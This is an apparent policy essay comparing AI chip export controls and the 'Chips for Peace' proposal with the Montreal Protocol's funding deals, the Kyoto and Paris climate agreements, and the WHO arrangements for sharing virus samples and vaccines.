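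The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. Beijing has denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). If the ban becomes law without a broad waiver, an American president could not offer China those chips in return for safety commitments while the ban lasted.

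### The Gulf and Indian deals

The Gulf deals are the clearest cases of the United States attaching conditions to chip exports. In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones, to prevent American technology from being diverted, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of the newest Blackwell chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

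Both countries wanted the chips enough to accept these terms. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its data centres before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The United States therefore has leverage over the Gulf. But the published conditions concern China, theft and investment, and do not require either company to test for biological risks or loss of control. G42's promises on biological risks come from its own voluntary framework.

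The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended further safeguards for these partnerships to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. This is also a competitive aim, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi could meet every such condition and still train a model that nobody had tested.

India has received easier terms. In February 2026 India and the United States promised in a joint statement to greatly increase trade in AI chips and other data-centre equipment. Later that month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) praises the group's diplomatic reach, noting that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other. Neither the statement nor the group makes India's access depend on precautions against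 dangerous AI. India is also not among the countries that newly need licences under the November rule. As with the 2008 nuclear exemption, Washington seems to value India as a partner against China more than it values specific Indian commitments.

### The case for "Chips for Peace"

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a much broader bargain in July 2024. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and together keep dangerous systems out of the hands of countries that stayed outside. An international body would set standards and check compliance, while national governments would enforce them. A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models. The argument depends on five premises:

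1. A frontier model from one badly regulated country could cause a catastrophe everywhere.
2. Nobody can build such a model without large numbers of advanced chips.
3. The United States and its allies can keep those chips from countries that refuse safety rules.
4. Other countries would value the benefits more than the freedom they gave up.
5. The members would enforce the rules on their own companies and agencies.

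O'Keefe supports the premise about catastrophe by saying that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that operators could lose control of an AI agent. He grants that models in 2024 were not very useful to an attacker, but argues for preparing rules in case later ones are. In Barrett's terms, he treats safety as a weakest-link problem.

The rules would be enforceable because training a frontier model takes large numbers of chips, so regulators could watch the biggest users of cloud computing and ignore almost everyone else. Open-weight models weaken this approach. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a small group can run a copy or remove its safeguards with far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. If a frontier model's weights were public, a government outside the agreement could download them instead of training its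 own model.

The allies' ability to withhold chips depends on whether other countries can get substitutes. O'Keefe admits that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan, unless China became a member. The threat of exclusion may also speed up the creation of such an industry, because a country that expects to lose its supply has good reason to develop its own, as South Africa did with reactor fuel.

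Substitutes also limit the safety rules a government will accept in return for access. Suppose access to American chips and models is worth 10 to a country and its best alternative is worth 4. The country should then accept rules with a burden of up to 6. If cheap Chinese chips and open-weight models raise the value of the alternative to 8, it will accept a burden of only 2, so the same offer secures much weaker rules.

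O'Keefe wants the benefits to be ambitious, and suggests subsidised use of frontier models, computing power reserved for running them, help in adapting them to local needs, and cash. He thinks poorer countries should help design the package, since some already feel that the International Atomic Energy Agency's programmes have fallen short. But the benefits must not help a country that takes them and then leaves. A supplier can easily cut off access to a model over the internet, but not to chips in a country's own data centre. Benefits that are safer for the supplier therefore make the recipient more dependent on it.

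Chips are also military assets. The same data centre can design medicines and analyse satellite images for targets. O'Keefe accepts that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does, so a blanket restriction would also block many harmless uses. Hardware that reports how a chip has been used might help, but he says nobody yet knows how well it would resist tampering by a capable government. Until it is shown to do so, the United States is unlikely to sell China its best chips in exchange for any safety promise, and China is unlikely to rely on chips that Washington could disable.

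The premise that members would regulate themselves has held up worst. O'Keefe warned that governments might regulate their leading companies or their own military projects too leniently. Because Trump's executive order leaves testing before release voluntary, the United States would be asking Brazil or Indonesia to accept a binding duty that it has not placed on OpenAI or Anthropic. It could remove this inconsistency by passing a law requiring such testing, without waiting for China or other countries.

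### Whether controls slow the race

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls are useful even if the bargain only partly works. They say a country with fewer chips will build dangerous systems later, which leaves more time for safety research and fewer countries that have to agree to a pause.

China's largest AI data centres have much less computing power than those in the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch attributes the gap to chips rather than electricity, since China has abundant energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites and leaves out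 the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Rented computing power seems to matter a lot to Chinese AI developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources saying the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips entirely. This is the most direct evidence that the November rule could slow a frontier developer, although a company that wants looser rules has a reason to stress the damage.

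The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. CSIS measured the American lead in May 2026 in months rather than years. Chinese companies are also replacing some of what they cannot buy. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia in training. Still, it lends some support to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would profit from looser controls. He argues that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency and cost American companies a huge market.

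The export rules do not oblige American companies to spend the extra time they gain on safety. If the companies use it to build faster, the controls will widen the lead without lowering the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard may also race even while the frontrunner pauses.

Critics add that the controls make safety talks harder. Chinese officials and journals constantly complain about the controls, as TC260's framework and the *Qiushi* essay show, but the talks have continued. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that earlier summits in 2026 produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. The two governments have kept the AI talks going partly by leaving chip controls out of them.

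AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* finds a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power technology and still signed arms control agreements. Those agreements limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask whether an AI agreement would also limit capabilities both sides already have, or would keep China in second place.

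The controls have probably slowed China's training of frontier models, though nobody has measured the effect well. They have not prevented modest cooperation on safety. They may have prevented more ambitious cooperation, but that is hard to test because neither government has publicly offered to trade chips for verified limits on frontier AI.

### The dispute over distillation

A company short of chips can also learn from a rival's stronger model through distillation. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can do this with just an account, without access to the stronger model's weights.

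Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 17 trillion in the earlier training example. Distillation on this scale can be a cheap way to teach a model particular skills, such as writing software or reasoning through a long problem, but it cannot replace the model's basic training.

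In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since AI companies everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and distillation is not itself illegal. The American complaint is that the Chinese companies used fake accounts and lacked permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

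It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls have less effect than the computing gap suggests, because some of what American companies learn with their chips reaches China anyway.

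Distillation can also create a safety problem. A developer that collects mainly useful answers from a model may copy its skill in biology or hacking without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, neither government can recall them.

The dispute also affects the bargain O'Keefe proposed, because one of its main benefits, subsidised access to frontier models, is what a company needs for distillation. American developers could check customers' identities and limit how many answers each one receives. These restrictions would also apply to universities and start-ups in India and Brazil, making the offer less attractive to the countries it is meant to win over.

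## Later deadlines and funding: the ozone and climate agreements

The November chip rule restricted Brazil's imports and offered nothing in return. By contrast, the governments that set out to protect the ozone layer asked developing countries to give up a set of useful chemicals, but allowed them ten more years than rich countries and paid much of the cost. Obligations that are lighter, later or subsidised for poorer countries within one agreement are called differentiated duties. Every member of the United Nations has joined the ozone treaty, and scientists have measured its effects in the air for decades, so it is a good test of whether such terms change what emerging powers do. Climate negotiators began with a cruder version of this idea and had to abandon it.

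### Why China and India stayed out in 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Sunlight breaks them apart in the upper atmosphere, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which developed countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

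A developing country could delay its cuts for ten years if it used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have raised its use to nearly 330,000 tonnes a year and kept the delay, when the whole world used roughly a million tonnes.

Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol would lose trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the restrictions were meant to keep producers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed.

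China and India still stayed out. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and Western companies were developing the substitutes and would own the patents. At a 1990 meeting in London, the Indian delegate said that the original text discriminated against developing countries, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Another delegate objected that developing countries would have to keep their use of the chemicals 70% below the level in developed countries.

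The absence of China and India mattered mainly because they might produce and use more of the chemicals later. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told the meeting that the protocol's 60 members already produced and consumed over 90% of the chemicals. But more than a third of the world's people lived in China and India, and most of them did not yet own a refrigerator.

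### The London deal of 1990

In London the members agreed to stop using the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000 instead of only halving their use. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, so their deadline became 2010. The members also created the Multilateral Fund, which the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) described as the first of its kind for a global environmental problem.

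The Multilateral Fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. That explains why the Fund lists its first budget as $160 million, while *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's technical panel (TEAP), gives $240 million. Margaret Thatcher likewise pledged at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

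Recipients also got an equal share of control. The Executive Committee, which approves the spending, began with seven members from developed countries, including the United States and Japan, and seven from developing ones, including Brazil and Mexico.

At the end of the meeting, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes much of the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the rules on sharing technology. The timing supports this, since both countries had refused the 1987 terms and accepted the 1990 ones. But the trade restrictions were starting to take effect in the same years, which gave any country that hoped to export refrigerators a reason to join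 even without a grant. It is therefore hard to say how much the Fund influenced the two countries' decisions.

The money also arrived slowly. *The phase continues*, in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, complained early on that India had received just over $10 million of the approximately $2 billion it had expected.

### How the Fund calculates a grant

The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the costs a country would not have had without the treaty. Suppose an Indian company uses 80,000 kg of a banned gas a year to make refrigerators. To switch to a substitute, it must spend $1 million on new equipment and $300,000 more on materials during the first years, but it will save $100,000 on other running costs. The incremental cost is therefore $1.2 million, or $15 for each kilogram of gas it stops using each year.

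The Fund sets cost-effectiveness limits for each industry. If the limit for refrigerators were $12 a kilogram, the Fund would recognise only $960,000 of the cost. It also doesn't pay for the share of a company that belongs to owners in developed countries. If a Japanese firm owned a quarter of the factory, the grant would fall to $720,000, and the company would have to find the other $480,000 or a cheaper way to convert. (These figures are illustrative. For its own forecasts, TEAP deducts an average of 15% for foreign ownership.)

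The formula limits what donors pay and lets recipients claim money based on a factory's actual costs rather than rely on a donor's goodwill. The Fund keeps some leverage by paying in instalments. In its plans for phasing out HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs, it withholds 10% of the refrigerator repair funding until the final year.

### What the money achieved

Over 35 years, the Multilateral Fund has spent or committed $4.5 billion on 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That is about $425,000 a project.

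The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds much more slowly because the gases last for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of these substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), written by an international scientific panel, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

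The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone missing from it peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The hole varies a lot with the weather, so one year is weak evidence, but the longer trend is also towards weaker holes. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The scientific panel estimates that the treaty will avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme case in which use of the chemicals kept growing by more than 3% a year.

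The largest known gap in the treaty is an exemption for feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the leaks are delaying the recovery by about seven years.

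In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of this is new money from donors, down from $525.6 million for the previous three years, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks that the technical panel's latest estimate of what developing countries need was between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The new budget is little more than half of the lower estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. The large unspent balance suggests that lack of money was not the only thing holding projects up.

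### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 was the standard gas for making insulating foam. Developing countries were supposed to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam still leaks it, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall steadily, and slightly faster over time. Around 2013 the decline slowed instead.

Scientists can work out global emissions from atmospheric readings without anyone's cooperation. The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and natural processes destroy about 2% of that, or 110,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, about 60,000 tonnes of new gas must have entered the air.

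In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, and colleagues announced that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes by 2014–2016. That put them about 25% above the 2002–2012 average, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. The size of the rise suggested new production, which no country had reported.

To find the source, other researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. These recorded higher peaks of CFC-11 than before when the wind carried polluted air from nearby. The researchers then traced the plumes back using computer models and weather data. They write in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before. The rise came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them, and accounted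 for at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because the stations could not detect emissions from western China or from much of the developing world.

The measurements could show where the gas came from but not who was using it. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that separate investigations by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, pointed to Chinese foam makers. The banned gas was cheaper for these companies than the legal substitutes. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, and stricter penalties took effect in 2024.

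Emissions fell quickly after scientists "raised a red flag," as Montzka put it to Inside Climate News (*A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*). By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly 10,000 less than in 2014–2017 and no more than before the rise began. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019.

The matter is somewhat less settled than that title suggests. Foam made during the years of illegal production may hold up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over decades. The 2022 scientific assessment also concluded that gaps in the monitoring network were too large for scientists to tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped.

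Still, this is unusually good evidence of an emerging power correcting a breach on its own territory without other countries imposing sanctions. It probably helped that the culprits were private companies rather than the state, and that the Fund had already paid for China to close its CFC plants, so Beijing had little to gain by defending them. It helped even more that the evidence came from stations China could not shut down because they were in neighbouring countries.

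The same methods have revealed other problems that are taking longer to solve. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still released 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical, more than a decade after most uses were banned. Some of this may come from exempted industrial processes. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that the committee decided in July 2026 to pilot projects for better monitoring. But in November the treaty's members could not agree on terms for the countries that would host new stations, most of them in the global South.

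### India's later timetable in the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced the older chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs too. This time they divided developing countries into two groups. The table uses dates from TEAP and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

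| Countries | Start | Next steps | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | Cuts from 2019 | Several steps | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | Freeze in 2024 | 10% by 2029, 30% by 2035 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 10% by 2032, 20% by 2037 | 85% by 2047 |

India and the other countries in the later group are hot, and their demand for air conditioning is growing fast. Income had little to do with the grouping, since Qatar and the UAE are among the richest countries in the world. Negotiators based the duties on the practical difficulty of cooling in hot climates, which avoided an argument over who still counts as a developing country. India starts later than China but has to make a deeper final cut.

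The first limits for developing countries are generous. A country's baseline combines its HFC use in a set of reference years with 65% of its baseline for HCFCs. India's reference years are 2024–2026, so higher HFC use in those years raises its limit. TEAP finds that both China and India already produce far less than their first targets would allow. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, but the limits in developing countries were too new and too loose to explain much of the drop.

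Reported figures may also be too low for the gas HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. The 2022 scientific assessment put global emissions at up to eight times the level scientists expected. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that eastern China's emissions fell from 8,000 to 5,600 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2023, a smaller cut than governments had promised, as the title indicates.

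By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, but added a declaration that China is not a developing country. The US government later proposed that the members reclassify China, which would have sped up China's cuts and ended its right to money from the Fund, but China remains in the developing group.

### From Kyoto to Paris

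In the 1992 climate convention, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities". In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, they applied this principle by setting targets only for developed countries, which promised to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The Montreal Protocol had instead given poorer countries a later deadline.

In July 1997, before negotiators met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate agreement that bound developed countries unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. Even a ten-year delay like the one in the ozone treaty would have failed this test. Yet the Senate had voted 83–0 in 1988 to approve the Montreal Protocol, which included that delay. Senators could accept different duties for developing countries, but by 1997 China was a large industrial competitor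 and the second-largest emitter of carbon dioxide. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

Kyoto's targets did not bind the two largest emitters, the United States and China. China became the largest emitter in about 2006, and global emissions kept rising even though most countries with binding targets met them.

The United States and China found a way out of the deadlock in November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national goals together. The United States would cut its emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from growing by around 2030. Both countries now had a goal, though the two goals were very different. The announcement also added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the old formula on responsibilities, so that a country's duties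 could change as it grew richer.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this approach to all countries. Each country chooses its own target, submits a new one every five years that should go further than the last, and reports on its progress. The target itself is not legally binding. On the last day of negotiations, American officials noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide cuts. They had the word changed to "should" because a binding duty would have needed the Senate's consent.

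The Paris Agreement gained almost universal membership, although the United States has since left twice. By 18 November 2026, 167 members had submitted new national plans, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from that month's UN climate conference. Fewer than 40 countries had targets under Kyoto. China, which had none, has now promised a 7–10% cut in emissions by 2035.

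The drawback of the Paris Agreement is that nobody can make a country set a more ambitious target. The Kyoto Protocol penalized a country that missed its target by requiring it to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30% added. But Canada, which was far off its target, withdrew in 2011, so the loss of the penalty matters less than a comparison of the two texts suggests.

The draft from the 2026 conference says expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C, in some projections made before the Paris Agreement, to about 2.6°C. The agreement accounts for only part of that drop, since solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper. The lower figure depends on every government doing what it has promised. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C. The draft also says warming will probably peak above 1.5°C, the level governments had hoped not to pass.

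Climate negotiators also had much larger costs to divide. In 2009 rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year by 2020, but they didn't reach that amount until 2022. The ozone fund's entire spending since 1991 would cover about 16 days at that rate. The fund can list the machines in a refrigerator factory, but governments have never agreed on what counts as climate finance or on the extra cost of converting an entire energy system.

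### Why the ozone problem was easier

A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. These companies expected to sell the substitutes, so a ban that threatened their CFC sales would also create a market for their new products. Scientists could also measure ozone loss, and voters understood the danger of skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if the United States acted alone. Cutting CFCs was the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so the ozone agreement's members never had to solve the prisoner's dilemma that some analysts see in AI.

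People involved in the ozone talks doubted that the arrangement would work elsewhere. In London one major donor insisted that the Fund should set no precedent for other negotiations, where conditions might differ. Pfluger reaches a similar conclusion about other environmental treaties. Neither had AI or biotechnology in mind, so any comparison with those fields is an inference.

Frontier AI best meets the condition of having few producers. A few companies develop the most capable models, and the supply chain for their chips is even more concentrated. Restrictions on chip sales could therefore pressure countries outside an agreement, as the ban on trading CFCs with non-members did. Biology does not meet this condition, because thousands of laboratories around the world have the relevant skills and equipment.

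Neither field has an obvious equivalent of the cheap substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold with another gas, but governments and companies want frontier AI for its capability, so a safer but weaker model is a worse product. AI has also not produced a harm like the ozone hole, which every government could measure and which grew until they acted. Covid-19 showed the danger of pandemics, but not how much of that danger comes from laboratories.

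Later deadlines are an even worse fit. Ozone depletion depends on the world's total emissions, so a ten-year delay for countries that used less than a tenth of the chemicals did limited damage. A pandemic, however, can start in whichever country has the weakest controls. In the earlier example of five states, giving the riskiest one ten more years at a 2% annual risk would mean an 18% chance that it causes a catastrophe in that time, compared with 1% if it met the common standard from the start.

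The incremental-cost formula is easier to adapt. A fund could calculate the cost of a laboratory's air filters, training and inspections much as the Multilateral Fund calculates the cost of a new production line, and it could pay for an Indian AI developer's safety tests. For these risks, poorer countries would need the money early enough to meet the same deadline as everyone else.

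## Sharing virus samples and vaccines

In the bargains over reactors, AI chips and refrigerants, Western governments held what the other side wanted. When a new virus appears, the first samples may instead be in a laboratory in Jakarta or São Paulo. Western health agencies and vaccine companies have traditionally needed those samples to track the virus and prepare a vaccine. For almost twenty years, developing countries have used this advantage to ask for benefit sharing, which promises countries that supply samples something in return, such as vaccines or money. They won it for influenza in 2011, but governments are still negotiating the terms for other diseases.

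### Indonesia stops sending samples

For decades, countries sent flu viruses to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) and asked for nothing in return. WHO experts chose the strains that seemed most likely to spread, and manufacturers made vaccines against them. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) puts the output at 250–300 million doses a year, most of which went to people in developed countries.

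Indonesia had the most human cases of H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but usually killed those it infected. In *Viral Sovereignty*, Hong (2018) counts 116 Indonesian cases between July 2005 and December 2007, 81% of them fatal. Scientists feared that a few mutations would let the virus spread easily from person to person.

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO, reportedly in response to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). WHO also acknowledged that some recipients had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied the originals. An Indonesian official complained to Intellectual Property Watch (2007) of an "unfair mechanism", because poor countries had no guarantee of getting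 the vaccines.

*Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) argues that Western alarm about bird flu made the dispute worse. Once governments saw H5N1 as a security threat, they rushed to stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs, which manufacturers could not make fast enough for everyone.

#### The claim of viral sovereignty

Indonesia claimed what became known as viral sovereignty, the right of a state to control access to viruses found on its territory. It borrowed the idea from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which requires outsiders to get a country's consent and agree on terms before using its genetic resources. Fidler considers Indonesia's legal position plausible. No treaty governed the flu network, and the international health rules then in force did not cover influenza.

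He still rejects the comparison with biodiversity. The convention was meant to help countries conserve and profit from plants and animals that their people had looked after. H5N1 had spread into Indonesia, and the government wanted to eradicate it. The samples were useful to humanity only if scientists shared them widely.

New International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, required states to give WHO "public health information" about dangerous outbreaks. The American delegation and WHO's director-general argued that this included samples. Others argued that "information" meant facts about a virus and did not include the virus itself. Fidler proposed that countries share samples unconditionally for surveillance and negotiate separately over vaccines. That would have protected public health but taken away Indonesia's leverage. His objections weaken the legal claim more than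 they weaken the complaint about who would get the vaccine.

In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, India and Brazil, mainly to help them make vaccines. Indonesia still withheld its samples until that September, when it resumed some sharing. By then the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, had asked for proposals for a fairer system. Garrett and Fidler suggested a stockpile in Hong Kong of more than 500 million vaccine doses, managed by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, but governments chose contracts with manufacturers instead.

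Indonesia's refusal was a gamble with lives at home and abroad, because nobody outside the country could check the newest strains for dangerous mutations. The gamble succeeded because H5N1 did not cause a pandemic. It also showed other developing countries that withholding samples could win concessions that years of complaints had not.

### The influenza framework of 2011

WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on 24 May 2011, as WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* records. It works as follows:

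1. A national laboratory that finds a flu virus with pandemic potential sends a sample to WHO's network. Under a standard agreement, the laboratories in the network should not seek patents on the material.
2. The network studies the virus and prepares versions of it that manufacturers can use to make vaccine.
3. A vaccine maker that wants this material signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a menu of six. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine, for example, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Other options involve antiviral drugs or licences for manufacturers in developing countries. WHO can negotiate the percentages between 5% and 20%.
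4. Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution, about $28 million in total, whether or not there is a pandemic.

The vaccine commitments apply to production in real time. A company that makes 50 million doses a week and owes 10% must provide 5 million that week, instead of waiting until its richer customers have enough.

By the end of 2025, the framework had produced more than 100 contracts and $350 million in contributions, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. Many of the contracts are with universities and other research institutions, which owe much less than vaccine makers do. Together the contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, 250,000 diagnostic kits and up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs.

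If companies made 4 billion doses in the first year of a flu pandemic, 11% would be 440 million, enough to give two doses each to less than 3% of the world's people. That might cover health workers in poorer countries, but few others.

The money has already improved surveillance. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that $79 million of the $142 million raised by the end of 2017 went towards preparedness. According to WHO, flu monitoring in Africa was once fragmented, but 35 countries there now track the disease at selected clinics and hospitals, and 33 report laboratory results to the global database. WHO is reporting on its own programme, and other donors also paid for laboratories. The gains also help Western countries, because they will hear about a new strain sooner.

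The promise to supply vaccines remains untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. The contracts were no help against Covid-19, which is caused by a coronavirus.

### Covid-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine developers in Europe and the United States began work within days. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, while richer countries were giving boosters. When southern African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded with travel bans.

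India, like Western governments, put its own citizens first. In spring 2021, during a deadly wave of infections at home, it restricted vaccine exports, which cut COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, off from its main supplier. Any agreement that relies on goodwill in a crisis would face the same pressure, wherever the vaccines are made.

Developing countries therefore wanted manufacturers to commit in advance. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States, which was leaving WHO, did not take part.

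Article 12 contains the bargain, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025).

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

In *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, Sassmannshausen and Cullinan (2026) describe the second part as a further 10% at cost and say both parts would also apply in lesser international emergencies. The treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database is looser. It allows each manufacturer flexibility, and for lesser emergencies it requires only that the annex include "options" for access.

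WHO's supply depends on how much of the world's production comes from participating companies, as well as on the percentage they set aside. Suppose the world makes 1 billion doses a month, but the companies that have signed contracts make only 60% of them. WHO would then have access to 120 million doses a month, of which at least 60 million would be free. The other 880 million would go to the buyers who had ordered them.

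Negotiators left the details to an annex because they could agree on the production share but not on which pathogens and data the system would cover, what the contracts would say or when a company would have to sign one. They were also short of time. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes a final session of more than 24 hours that stalled over whether technology transfer should be strictly voluntary. The adopted text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed".

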